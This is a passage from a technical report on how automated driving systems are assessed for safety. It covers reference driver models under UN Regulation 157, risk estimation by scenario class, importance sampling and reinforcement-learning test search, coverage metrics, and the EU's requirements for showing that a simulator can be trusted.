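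The JRC has since tested whether the FSM can also rank preventable cut-ins by difficulty. Each authority picks its own values for the track tests under Regulation 157, and such a ranking would help authorities choose a few tests that cover the whole range. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) ran cut-in tests and concluded that the tests were feasible and that the FSM sorted preventable cases effectively by difficulty. This supports using the model to plan tests, but it does not answer the criticism from the near-crash study, because a model can rank cases correctly and still put the boundary between preventable and unpreventable in the wrong place.

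UNECE does not appear to have taken up the criticism. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), the forum unanimously adopted changes to the terminology and the lane-change rules, with no mention of the driver models.

### Surprise, safe distances and other alternatives

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has a reference driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents a sober driver who is looking at the right place when the conflict starts. Olleja and colleagues describe it as a model that responds to surprise. The simulated driver has expectations about what other road users will do, and revises them when something contradicts them. If the driver expects a car to stay in its lane, a sudden swerve contradicts that expectation much faster than a slow drift does, so the response time depends on the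 situation. Neither model in Annex 3 adjusts its response time to urgency in this way. According to Kristiansson, Waymo's reference driver can also steer.

Olleja and colleagues recommend considering the approach, but it would be harder to write into a regulation. Anyone can measure whether a car has moved 0.375 metres, but deciding when a hypothetical driver would have been surprised requires assumptions about what that driver expected, and small changes in those assumptions could change whether a collision must be avoided. A company that builds its own benchmark also has an interest in the result, so an authority would want someone else to validate the model on crashes and near-crashes that Waymo did not select.

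A simpler repair would be to change how the existing models recognise a lane change. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) describes an analysis of 1,073 lane changes near Gothenburg that led to a definition based on lateral speed as well as position. With this definition, the competent and careful driver model would react sooner to a swerve, and the FSM could ignore a slow wobble. Another option is to learn the warning signs from data. *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025) criticises rule-based models of lane changes for relying on predefined conditions and proposes a probabilistic model instead.

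Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, starts from rules of conduct instead of human reaction times. Its best-known rule defines the minimum distance to the vehicle ahead:

*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*).

Here *v* and *u* are the speeds of the following and leading vehicles, and *ρ* is the response time. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the follower accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes only at *b*, while the leader brakes at its maximum, *B*. A follower that keeps this distance cannot hit the leader as long as these assumptions hold. Setting *a* to zero and using the FSM's values for the other parameters gives the FSM's unsafe distance, which is 58 metres in the cut-in example.

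The guarantee depends on the assumed values being realistic. If the leading car can brake at 9 m/s² instead of 7, the required distance grows by 6 metres, but on a busy motorway other drivers cut into long gaps more often. Mattas and colleagues also object that RSS, like the older driver models, treats the driver's reaction as all or nothing. A defensive driver eases off before the distance becomes unsafe, and their comparison found that such anticipation greatly reduces the number of unpreventable scenarios.

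### Which human, and from what moment

All these models depend on a choice of which human driver to imitate. The European Commission defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle. UNECE compares the system with a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle, and British law has adopted a similar standard. The two definitions can lead to very different requirements. As an example of an acceptance criterion, the Commission suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation, a figure based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars, which includes accidents caused by drunk, tired and distracted drivers.

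The average driver is the easiest human benchmark to beat, because a system could do it just by avoiding crashes caused by drink and fatigue, even if it handled emergencies worse than an attentive person. Replacing average drivers with something slightly better would save lives, and a stricter rule might delay that. But a careful driver who switched on such a system would be less safe than when driving themselves. Pedestrians would also have reason to object to a new technology that repeated the failings of human drivers.

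How people actually drive is a poor guide to how careful drivers should drive. Olleja reports an analysis of more than 6,000 hours of driving in cars with driver-monitoring cameras. When people followed another car by only 0.7 seconds, they looked away from the road somewhat less, which reduced their estimated crash risk by about a quarter but still left it far higher than at longer distances. A model fitted to these drivers would reproduce their habit of following too closely and looking away.

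An attentive, skilled human driver is a more defensible benchmark than a machine. UNECE was right to choose one, even if its first model does not behave like such a driver. The strictest rule would require automated vehicles to avoid every collision that a machine could avoid, and the EU's cut-in formula, with its delay of 0.1 seconds, is already close to that. Authorities would have to update such a rule regularly as sensors and brakes improve, whereas human reaction times stay much the same.

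A single model driver gives a pass or a fail for each scenario. Researchers can also simulate a population of drivers, from cautious to aggressive, and estimate how many crashes and injuries a system would prevent. This works for comparing a system with average risk, but it doesn't clearly show whether a particular collision was acceptable.

The benchmark also depends on when the comparison starts. Safety researchers distinguish crash avoidance, an immediate response to an imminent collision, from conflict avoidance, which means driving so that the danger does not arise. The cut-in formula measures only crash avoidance, so it excuses more collisions if a vehicle passes a queue of stationary cars quickly than if it slows down, as a careful driver would. At 60 km/h, the EU formula excuses a collision with any car that pulls out less than 27 metres ahead. At 30 km/h, the distance shrinks to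 8 metres.

Both regulations separately require anticipatory behaviour, but neither quantifies it. One reason may be that anticipation is hard to score without rewarding excessive caution. A vehicle that braked whenever another vehicle drifted slightly in the next lane would rarely hit anything in front of it, but the drivers behind would find it unpredictable. Olleja points to "drivership", meaning conduct that matches what society expects on the road, as something authorities should assess alongside safety.

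Human benchmarks are least useful for mistakes that no human would make. Any competent driver would stop for a pale trailer standing across the road in bright light, so if an ADS hits one, the collision was clearly preventable. But such cases are hard to find beforehand. The scenarios in Annex 3 vary speeds, distances and lateral movement, because these determine whether a human can react in time. They do not vary the trailer's colour, and the simulated driver is always given the other vehicle's exact position.

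A comparison of totals can hide such mistakes. Suppose an ADS prevents 90 of every 100 collisions that human drivers would have had, but causes 20 new ones. The total falls from 100 to 30, but the victims of those 20 collisions would have been safe with almost any human driver. Regulation 157 forbids manufacturers to offset risks between scenarios, but an auditor can enforce this only for scenarios that someone has identified.

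## From scenario classes to test cases and a risk estimate

A reference driver can show whether an ADS should have avoided a particular collision. To compare its system with an acceptance criterion, such as one death per 10 million hours, a manufacturer must also estimate how often collisions would happen in service. Test results do not show this directly, because engineers test dangerous situations far more often than they occur in traffic.

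### Adding up the risk

The crash risk per hour is a sum over the classes of scenario in the catalogue, plus a remainder:

*R* = *λ*₁*p*₁ + *λ*₂*p*₂ + … + *λ*ₖ*p*ₖ + *R*₀

For each class, *λ* is the number of times per hour that the vehicle encounters it, and *p* is the probability that an encounter ends in a crash. Encounters within a class differ in speed, distance and other parameters, so *p* is an average weighted by how often each combination of values occurs in traffic. *R*₀ is the risk from situations outside the catalogue. To estimate injuries instead of crashes, engineers also include the probability that a crash injures someone.

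The numbers in this example are invented.

| Class | Encounters per hour | Crashes per encounter | Crashes per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 20 | 1 in 100 million | 0.2 |
| Cut-in | 5 | 1 in 5 million | 1.0 |
| Stationary vehicle in the lane | 0.01 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |
| Not in the catalogue | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 2.7 |

The total risk is about one crash in 370,000 hours. Stationary vehicles contribute more risk than braking cars, although the ADS meets them 2,000 times less often. The last row, which covers uncatalogued situations, is the least certain. If one in 10 of these situations ended in a crash, instead of one in 100, the total risk would more than quadruple.

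In *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of calculation to an adaptive cruise control with a human driver as backup. They took the encounter rates from 63 hours of driving and the crash probabilities from simulation. Cars ahead braked 20.6 times an hour and cut-ins happened only 4.7 times an hour, but cut-ins carried three times the risk, with one moderate or worse injury in about 57,000 hours. The simulated driver prevented nearly all the injuries that braking cars would have caused, but almost none of those from cut-ins.

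Their formula has no *R*₀. It assumes that every situation in the ODD belongs to at least one class. They do not specify how many classes that would take, but suggest an existing list of 67 as a starting point.

The encounter rates are also less reliable than they appear. All 63 hours came from one 50-kilometre route in daytime and good weather, and the encounters did not occur at a constant rate. Putze and colleagues' objection to ISO's example applies here too, because an ADS that leaves longer gaps than human drivers will probably meet more cut-ins.

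Some conditions, such as low sun, last for a while instead of happening at a moment, which makes *λ* awkward to use. For these conditions, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) multiplies the share of driving time spent in the condition by the rate of hazardous behaviour during it.

A regulator could also limit the risk in each class separately, as *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes. This would turn Regulation 157's ban on offsetting risks between scenarios into numerical limits, but the result would depend on how the classes are divided. For example, splitting cut-ins into left and right would roughly halve the rate in each class, which could turn a fail into a pass without any change to the vehicle.

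### Choosing the test cases

Most of the work goes into estimating *p*. Engineers can choose concrete cases from a class in several ways, not all of which produce a probability.

| Method | Cases it favours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | None; regular steps through each range | A map of failures; a risk estimate only if engineers weight each case by its frequency |
| Random sampling | Those common in traffic | A risk estimate, after very many runs |
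| Importance sampling | Dangerous ones, with a correction | A risk estimate, after far fewer runs |
| Search by optimisation or learning | Those that make the system fail | Failures only |
| Learned traffic with known probabilities | Dangerous manoeuvres, with a correction | Failures and a risk estimate |

A grid shows where failures begin, such as the gap at which the vehicle no longer avoids a collision in a cut-in. The share of grid points that end in a crash is not a crash probability, because a cut-in at 2 metres counts as much as one at 40, however often each occurs in traffic. Grids also grow quickly, and JAMA's had 28,500 combinations for a single cut-in entry. Betschinske and colleagues point out that wider steps require fewer tests but cover less, and that any grid relies on the relevant properties changing smoothly between steps. That assumption seems reasonable for braking distance,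 but less so for a neural network's ability to recognise an object.

Random sampling draws cases as often as they occur in traffic, and the estimate of *p* is simply the number of crashes divided by the number of runs. To get within 30% of the true value with 90% confidence, engineers need

*n* ≈ (1.645 / 0.3)² / *p* ≈ 30 / *p*

runs, or enough to produce about 30 crashes. For the cut-ins in the example, that means 150 million simulations.

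### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this number by testing dangerous cases more often than they occur in traffic and then correcting for the difference. Let *f*(*x*) be the frequency of case *x* in traffic and *g*(*x*) its frequency in the test. Each crash in case *x* then has weight *f*(*x*) / *g*(*x*), and the estimate of *p* is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

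Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 is both very close and very slow, that the ADS crashes in one in 500 of these dangerous cut-ins, and that it never crashes in the others. The overall crash rate is then one in 5 million cut-ins, as in the table. If engineers draw half of their test cases from the dangerous group, these cases are 5,000 times as common as in traffic, so each crash gets a weight of 1/5,000. In 30,000 runs, 15,000 cases are dangerous and about 30 end in a crash. The estimate is 30 × (1/5,000) / 30,000, or one in 5 million, and it is as precise as an estimate from 150 million ordinary runs.

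The correction works only if the test includes every kind of case that could end in a crash. Suppose the ADS also crashes in one in 10 million ordinary cut-ins, perhaps because it fails to recognise an unusual vehicle, and that these crashes make up a third of the total. A test that drew only from the dangerous group would never find them. If half of the runs came from outside the group, the estimate would be correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but 15,000 ordinary runs would have only a 0.15% chance of including such a crash. Nearly every test would therefore underestimate the risk by a third, and its results would not show the error.

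Engineers do not usually know in advance which cases are dangerous for a particular system. In their cruise-control study, de Gelder and colleagues first ran 10,000 ordinary cases, picked the 200 with the lowest time to collision (TTC), and drew new cases from a distribution fitted to those 200. This method works well when danger comes from speed and distance. It is less likely to find a perception failure that depends on something the parameters leave out, such as the colour of a trailer.

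In principle, the same correction could shorten road tests if a company sent its fleet along difficult routes and weighted the results. Betschinske and colleagues found no published example of this, and they doubt that anyone can describe real routes with few enough parameters to calculate the weights.

### Uncertain traffic statistics

Importance sampling does not correct errors in *f*. As with the limits on foreseeable cut-ins, the result depends on the tail of a curve fitted to very few extreme cases.

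The choice of curve can greatly change the estimated risk. In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) compared two fitting methods, using 2,916 cut-ins recorded on German motorways and a simulated driver based on the Fuzzy Safety Model. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve around each recorded cut-in and adds the curves up. Normalizing flows train a neural network to reshape a simple distribution until it matches the data. With the same recordings and driver, kernel density estimation gave a crash probability about 40 times as high as normalizing flows did.

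Nobody knows the true value, so the comparison cannot show which estimate is closer. The neural network predicted held-out cut-ins better overall, but it did no better on extreme cut-ins and did worse with little data. Kernel density estimation may exaggerate the tails. The simulations added very little uncertainty. A manufacturer could therefore report a crash probability with a narrow error margin, while another competent team using the same recordings got an estimate one-fortieth as large. An authority should ask for results from more than one fitting method.

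### Searching for failures

The only aim of a search is to make the system fail. An optimiser runs a case, measures how close it came to a crash, changes the parameters to bring the next one closer, and repeats. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and here it is rewarded when the ADS fails. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) trained a program this way. It found that dense fog disabled the vehicle's perception, which made the vehicle stop in the middle of a drive.

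A developer can use such a result to improve perception or to exclude dense fog from the ODD. It does not give a risk estimate, because the program picked fog for its effect, regardless of how often fog occurs. The number of failures found depends on how good the search is, so two systems' totals are comparable only if the same search ran on both with the same effort. Finding no failures does not put a limit on the crash rate either, since a better search might have found some.

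*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) combines a learned search with importance sampling. In the simulator, the surrounding vehicles normally drive like those in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a hostile manoeuvre with a probability that a neural network has learned. The software divides the natural probability of each step by its probability in the test, then multiplies these ratios to get the weight of the whole drive. If a car would naturally cut in abruptly at one such moment in 10,000 but does so at one in ten during the test, that step contributes a factor of 1/1,000.

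Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the related task of finding rare crashes because most of the training data was uneventful. The researchers removed the uneventful moments and joined the critical ones, discarding 99.3% of the time steps, and the network could then learn from the rest.

| Test environment | Tests in natural traffic | Tests with learned traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
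| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track, with virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |

All the counts are for the same 30% precision. In the first simulation, the learned traffic raised the crash rate from about one in 6 million drives to one in 310, and the weighted results matched those from natural traffic, including the types of crash. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,400 tests would have been enough. The actual number was ten times higher because unequal weights make an estimate less precise.

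Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the result in simulated natural traffic. Any error in that simulation carries over to the estimates, and the 40-fold difference between two fits to the same cut-ins suggests how large such errors can be. The study also varied only road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so it would have missed a crash caused by a pale trailer against a bright sky. The researchers think the method could also include weather, road markings and lighting with more data.

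Newer work also tries to produce more informative cases. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) uses a risk field, which assigns a level of danger to the vehicle's surroundings, so that a learning program gets feedback frequently rather than only after a rare crash. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026) uses the kind of AI model behind image generators to create driving scenes at a chosen level of risk, including rare and severe ones that people overlook when they design scenarios by hand. To turn results from such scenes into crashes per hour, engineers would still need to know how often each scene occurs in traffic and how often the generator produces it, because a scene's level of danger does not determine its frequency.

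### When the parameters distort the result

All these methods describe a scenario with a few numbers, and the description can change which systems pass. UN Regulation 157's guidance on driver models represents a cut-in by the two vehicles' speeds, the gap between them and a constant lateral speed, but real drivers speed up, brake and hesitate while they change lanes.

De Gelder and Op den Camp measured the effect in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), using 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases of a car ahead braking from German motorway recordings. They simulated each case with ten starting gaps, first with the recorded movements of the other vehicles and then with simplified versions. Four driver models took the place of an ADS. The researchers checked whether each simplified test gave the same pass or fail result as the recorded one.

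For braking, the simplification used in Regulation 157 did badly under most combinations of driver model and pass criterion, mainly because the simplified tests missed failures that occurred with the recorded movements. Averaging is a likely reason. If a car brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds and then at 8 m/s² for one, its mean deceleration is 4 m/s². A test at that constant value never includes the hard braking at the end, so a system could pass it and still hit a car that brakes this way.

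For cut-ins, adding the other car's average acceleration as a parameter brought the results closer to the recordings. Treating the lane change as instantaneous generally made the results less accurate, this time by producing failures that did not happen with the recorded movements. No description was best for every driver model. Two of the models were very sensitive to small changes in the acceleration of the cars ahead during cut-outs, so a description that suited a more anticipatory driver would have given inaccurate results for them.

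The study used driver models and artificially shortened gaps, so it does not show how many approved vehicles the problem affects. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend amending Regulation 157 to make manufacturers justify their parameters. The requirement would be modest, since a manufacturer with recordings can run the same comparison on its own system. Each added parameter makes *f* harder to estimate and the range of cases harder to cover, so adding parameters without limit is not a solution.

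### What coverage measures count

A manufacturer also has to show that its scenarios cover the ODD. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) calls for the safety case to state this coverage alongside the test results. The measured coverage depends heavily on what one chooses to count.

One coverage measure is based on the ODD. Engineers label each recorded scenario with tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle alongside on the left", and check whether every scenario class contains at least *n* examples with each tag. A class–tag pair with *N* examples scores *N*/*n*, up to a maximum of 1, and the coverage is the average score over all pairs. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) reports a trial on more than 200,000 motorway scenarios, with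 ten classes and 18 tags. Coverage was 100% for *n* = 10 but lower for *n* = 100, because some pairs were rare. For instance, the recordings contained only 12 cases in which the vehicle changed lanes ahead of another while a nearby vehicle moved to the right.

The 18 tags described only the types, positions and movements of vehicles, so a set of scenarios could score 100% without including any in rain. The measure also treats each tag separately, so a set with many trucks and many vehicles alongside might contain no truck alongside.

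Other measures check whether the classes account for everything in the recordings. In the same trial, at least one class applied during about 75% of the recorded time. Adding a class for driving with no vehicle ahead would have raised this to 100%, but so would adding a single class called "driving on a motorway", which would be useless for testing. A stricter measure checks individual vehicles. The classes accounted for every vehicle within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, but missed some within 15 metres, mostly in traffic jams, where the second car ahead is also close.

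For parameter combinations, engineers can divide each range into steps and count the share of cells that contain a test. This has the same weaknesses as a grid, and it ignores anything that is not a parameter. Grouping scenarios by similarity does not avoid the problem. According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of search methods, the coverage of such groups depends on how complete the chosen features are, so leaving out brightness would hide the case of the pale trailer.

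### Estimating what is missing

Tests can cover every class in a catalogue that is itself incomplete. If a class of situation occurs at random *λ* times per hour on average, the probability that it has not appeared in *T* hours of recordings is e^(−*λT*). A class that occurs once in 100 hours has a 53% chance of being absent from 63 hours of recordings. As in the zero-event test, a class that occurs once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours to record with 95% confidence. If there are 100 classes that rare, about five will probably still be missing after 30,000 hours.

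Driving a fleet for more hours provides no data about roads it never uses, so European projects are connecting scenario databases from different countries to let manufacturers search them together. Manufacturers should find more scenario classes this way, but it becomes harder to estimate how often each class occurs, because the same situation makes up very different shares of an accident database and a database of everyday driving.

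The Good–Turing method can estimate one of the two factors in *R*₀, the rate at which kinds of situation not yet seen occur. If 10,000 hours of recordings contain exactly one kind of situation that occurred only once, the estimated rate is about one in 10,000 hours, as in the example at the start of this section. This figure is very rough because it rests on a single observation. The other factor is the probability that the ADS crashes in such a situation, and no test can measure it, because nobody knows what the situation is. It would be cautious to assume that every such situation ends in a crash, but that would put *R*₀ at 100 crashes per million hours, about 60 times the risk from the three catalogued classes combined. Any lower figure needs an argument about how the ADS behaves in unfamiliar situations, for instance evidence that it reliably slows down.

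## Showing that a simulator can be trusted

Most of the test cases behind a risk estimate run only in a simulator. If the simulated brakes respond faster than real ones, or the simulated camera works in glare that would blind a real one, millions of runs will produce a precise but wrong estimate of the crash rate. Manufacturers therefore have to establish simulation credibility, meaning documented grounds for trusting a simulator's results for a stated use and within stated limits.

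The 2022 text of the European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 allows approval tests in simulation, on a track and on the road, but forbids approval based solely on simulation. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, except any that fall outside the ODD. The set includes lane changes, junctions, crossing pedestrians and cyclists, cut-ins and parking.

Simulation can then cover what these tests leave out. An authority has time to test only a few cut-ins on a few days, but the manufacturer must show that the vehicle is safe at every combination of speed, distance, curve and brightness in the ODD. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), voluntary guidance from the Commission's research centre (JRC), describes four levels of reliance on simulation. At the lowest, engineers use it only to develop the system or become familiar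 with it. At the second, they use it to explore the system's behaviour and run a selection of critical cases. At the third, simulation results count as evidence for part of the test domain, and physical tests cover the rest. At the highest, simulation replaces physical tests completely, which the EU's rule does not allow.

"Simulation" covers several set-ups, which differ in how much of the vehicle is real.

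| Set-up | What is real | What is simulated | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Computers, vehicle and surroundings | Very large numbers of scenarios |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Software and control units | Vehicle and surroundings | Failures of electronic components |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole car, on a test bed or track | Surroundings | Dangerous manoeuvres with real brakes |
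| Driver-in-the-loop | A person at the controls | Vehicle and surroundings | Communication between driver and system |
| Reprocessing | The software and recorded sensor data | Computers | Perception |

Adding real parts to a test does not always make it more realistic. When a real car drives on a track among virtual vehicles, the test equipment usually bypasses the car's sensors and sends it a list of objects. The brakes and tyres are real, but the list would include a pale trailer that the car's camera might have missed.

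### The evidence the EU asks for

Part 4 of the regulation's Annex III divides credibility into five properties. The right-hand column lists questions about how these properties apply to the case of the pale trailer against a bright sky.

| Property | What the manufacturer has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulator can do, and the risks of using it | Can it reproduce a low sun? |
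| Accuracy | How closely it matches real data | Is the contrast between trailer and sky the same as in real images? |
| Correctness | That its data and algorithms are sound and robust | Does the result change if the software calculates in smaller steps? |
| Usability | What training and experience its users need | Do the engineers know that nobody has checked the camera model at dusk? |
| Fitness for purpose | That it suits the ODD and the assessment | Does the vehicle drive at hours when the sun is that low? |

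The evidence starts with version control. The manufacturer must store every version of the simulator that produced data for the approval, describe the changes between versions, and be able to trace each result to the version and settings that produced it. If the simulator includes random behaviour, the manufacturer must also measure how much the results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly, so that an investigator can reproduce a suspicious result.

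The manufacturer must also explain why it trusts the people who validate the simulator and those who run the tests, for example by showing how it applies the quality standard ISO 9001. A sound simulator can still produce bad evidence if its users do not know its limits. The manufacturer must also explain how it checks the quality of any models or data from outside suppliers.

The "pedigree" of data is the record of where they came from and how good they are. Ciuffo and colleagues point out that a model cannot be more faithful than the measurements behind it. For instance, if the track equipment is accurate only to 0.05 seconds, the manufacturer cannot use it to show that simulated braking starts within 0.01 seconds of real braking.

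The manufacturer decides how much the simulation may differ from reality and justifies that tolerance for the purpose of the test. The regulation sets no threshold, and Ciuffo and colleagues think that finding meaningful thresholds for every kind of simulation is practically impossible. The regulation also requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way outside them, which no finite set of comparisons can guarantee. The JRC guidance is more realistic and calls for manufacturers to state the range they have validated and how far they extrapolate beyond it.

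Engineers check a simulator's code for programming errors and its calculations for numerical errors. A simulator calculates movement in time steps, and if each step lasts 0.1 seconds, a car closing at 30 km/h gets 0.8 metres closer per step. Engineers can shorten the steps until the result stops changing. In a sensitivity analysis, they vary the inputs slightly to find which ones affect the result most and so need the most careful calibration. For a cut-in near the limit, the braking delay is likely to be one of these inputs.

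The main evidence is a comparison with real tests. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend validating the individual models as well as the complete simulator, because errors in the models can cancel out when they run together. For example, a simulated camera might react too late while the simulated brakes act too early. For the complete simulator, they suggest first replaying a recorded drive along its original path and comparing the raw sensor data, then comparing what the perception software detects, and only then letting the ADS drive. The simulated car follows the recorded path in the first two steps, so any differences from the real data cannot be due to it taking another path.

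The choice of measure affects how good the match looks. A common one is the root mean square error,

RMSE = √(Σ(*s*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)² / *N*),

where *s*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are the simulated and real values at each of *N* moments. Suppose that the deceleration rises to 6 m/s² over 0.3 seconds in both, but 0.1 seconds too early in the simulator. Over a two-second recording, the RMSE is 0.73 m/s². If the recording includes another eight seconds of steady driving, the RMSE falls to 0.33, although the simulator is no better.

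Engineers also have to align the two recordings in time. One widespread method, which the JRC guidance describes, sets time zero at the moment a signal first reaches a chosen value. If that signal is the deceleration itself, the alignment hides the 0.1-second error. To measure a braking delay, engineers have to align the recordings on an outside event, such as the other car crossing the lane marking.

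Finally, the manufacturer must estimate the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and work out its combined effect on the results. It must then add safety margins where the uncertainty makes them necessary.

All this evidence goes into a "simulation handbook". The manufacturer delivers it with the matching version of the simulator and its data, and keeps it up to date as long as the simulator is in use.

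### How criticality sets the depth of the assessment

How thoroughly a tool must be assessed depends on how severe the consequences of a wrong result could be and how strongly the result influences the judgement of the ADS. Some tools need a full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides on those in between.

Ciuffo and colleagues suggest a NASA matrix for combining the two factors. A simulator's influence is negligible if there are ample test data for the real system in its real environment, and controlling if there are no such data, no data from similar systems and no other credible model. Under this scheme, a camera simulator that provided the only evidence about performance in low sun would need a full assessment, because an error could be fatal.

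A simulator has the most influence where physical tests are scarce, but validating it requires those tests. Manufacturers can easily validate simulated braking on a dry track, where they could have relied on physical tests anyway. To validate a simulation of a child running out in fog, they have to use separate tests of parts of the scenario, such as how fog weakens a lidar signal and how the vehicle brakes when it detects a dummy late.

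### From a braking delay to a safety margin

The cut-in from the earlier examples (100 km/h against 70 km/h) shows how a manufacturer could derive a margin. Suppose, with invented figures, that the manufacturer stages the cut-in 20 times on a track and simulates it with the same speeds and distances. In the simulator, the ADS starts braking 0.25 seconds after the other car reaches the measuring point just inside the lane. On the track, it starts 0.05 seconds later on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.04 seconds.

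Until the ADS brakes, the gap shrinks at a constant rate, so each hundredth of a second of delay takes a hundredth of a second off the time to collision (TTC). The average difference therefore costs 0.05 seconds of TTC, or 0.4 metres. But a margin of 0.05 seconds would be too small for about half of all real runs. To cover 95% of future runs with 95% confidence after 20 measurements, assuming a normal distribution, the manufacturer has to add 2.4 standard deviations:

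margin = 0.05 + 2.4 × 0.04 ≈ 0.15 s, or 1.2 metres.

UN Regulation 157 requires the system to avoid this collision if the time to collision (TTC) at the measuring point is above 1.04 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² to remove the speed difference uses 0.69 seconds of TTC, ignoring the time the brakes need to reach full force. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, the simulated vehicle avoids every collision above 0.94 seconds, so it appears to pass with 0.1 seconds to spare. Adding the margin for simulator error raises this limit to 1.09 seconds. The simulation is good evidence for cut-ins with a TTC above 1.09 seconds, but between 1.04 and 1.09 seconds the manufacturer needs track tests, a more accurate simulator or a vehicle that brakes sooner.

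Correcting the simulated delay by 0.05 seconds would not help, because the spread would remain and the limit would still be 1.09 seconds. Even unlimited track runs would lower the limit only to 1.06 seconds. The right remedy depends on the cause of the spread. The regulation calls for manufacturers to separate variation that belongs to the process from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. If the real sensors inherently vary in how fast they detect the other car, only a change to the vehicle will reduce the spread. A better model will reduce it if the cause is that the simulator ignores the angle of the sun.

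Other errors add to the spread. If the real deceleration varies around 6 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2, the TTC needed for braking has a standard deviation of about 0.023 seconds. The standard deviations of independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares, which gives √(0.04² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.046 seconds, so the delay still causes most of the spread. When many inputs are uncertain, engineers use Monte Carlo simulation instead. They run the test many times, drawing a new random value for each input every time, and measure the spread of the results.

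The JRC guidance also offers significance tests, which assume that the simulator is accurate unless the data show otherwise. A manufacturer can therefore pass more easily by testing less. With the average and spread above, a test at the usual 5% level would clearly reject the simulator after 20 track runs (*t* = 5.6, against a limit of 2.1) but would not reject it after four (*t* = 2.5, against 3.2). Authorities should prefer a margin based on the measured spread because it has the opposite effect, growing to 0.26 seconds with only four runs.

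Neither method accounts for rare failures. If the camera misses the other car completely once in 500 cut-ins, there is a 96% chance that 20 track runs will include no misses, in which case the calculated margin will be far too small.

### Simulated sensors

Simulating how a vehicle moves is comparatively easy, because the physics is well known and several ISO standards describe how to validate the models. Sensors are harder to simulate. Ciuffo and colleagues sort radar and lidar models into three levels of fidelity, and the same distinction is useful for cameras.

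- **Low:** The model reads the positions of other road users directly from the simulator, perhaps hiding those outside its field of view. It would never overlook a pale trailer.
- **Medium:** The model misses or invents objects with set probabilities, which may depend on shape, material or weather. It could overlook the trailer, but only as often as its designers specified.
- **High:** The model calculates the signal that would reach the sensor. Low contrast could make the software miss the trailer without anyone having planned it, provided that the simulated sun, paint and lens are realistic.

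Ciuffo and colleagues want manufacturers to use the highest fidelity in tests where perception is critical. Detailed models are slow, so manufacturers that need millions of runs usually simulate most scenarios at low fidelity and a subset at high fidelity. That works for braking and steering, but if the fast model cannot simulate a failure to detect the trailer, its results will not show that this scenario needs a high-fidelity run.

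The JRC guidance describes how to validate a camera model for lane markings. Engineers first check the simulated lens and exposure, for instance with test charts. They then compare the contrast between marking and road in real and simulated images, first in ideal conditions and then in poor ones. Finally, they check whether the detection software responds the same way to both sets of images. For the trailer, the relevant figure would be its contrast with the sky. If the trailer is 5% brighter than the sky in reality but 30% brighter in the simulator, the software may detect it every time in simulation but miss it on the road.

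Here too, averages can hide dangerous cases. One measure divides the area shared by the real and simulated detection boxes by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. If the simulator matches reality perfectly in 990 of 1,000 images but detects a trailer that the real system missed in the other ten, the average is still 0.99. Another measure divides the number of occupied cells on the simulated map by the number on the real one. It can equal 1 even if the simulator puts a lorry in the wrong lane.

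The regulation and the JRC guidance describe these methods but do not give a typical or permitted gap for any sensor. Two manufacturers could therefore both validate their camera models, one to within a few percent and the other much more loosely. An authority can compare the two models only if the handbooks report the same measures under the same conditions.

### Simulated road users

Simulators get other road users either from recordings or from models of driver behaviour. Recorded drivers move realistically but do not react. If the ADS brakes earlier than the car in the recording did, the recorded vehicle behind will drive into it, even though a real driver would probably have avoided the collision. Modelled drivers do react, but if they always make room when the ADS merges, merging will look safer than it is.

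Errors of this kind can be large. Simplified braking hid failures in de Gelder and Op den Camp's tests, and fitting a different curve to the same cut-ins changed the estimated crash probability 40-fold. Better models of sensors and brakes would not reduce either error.

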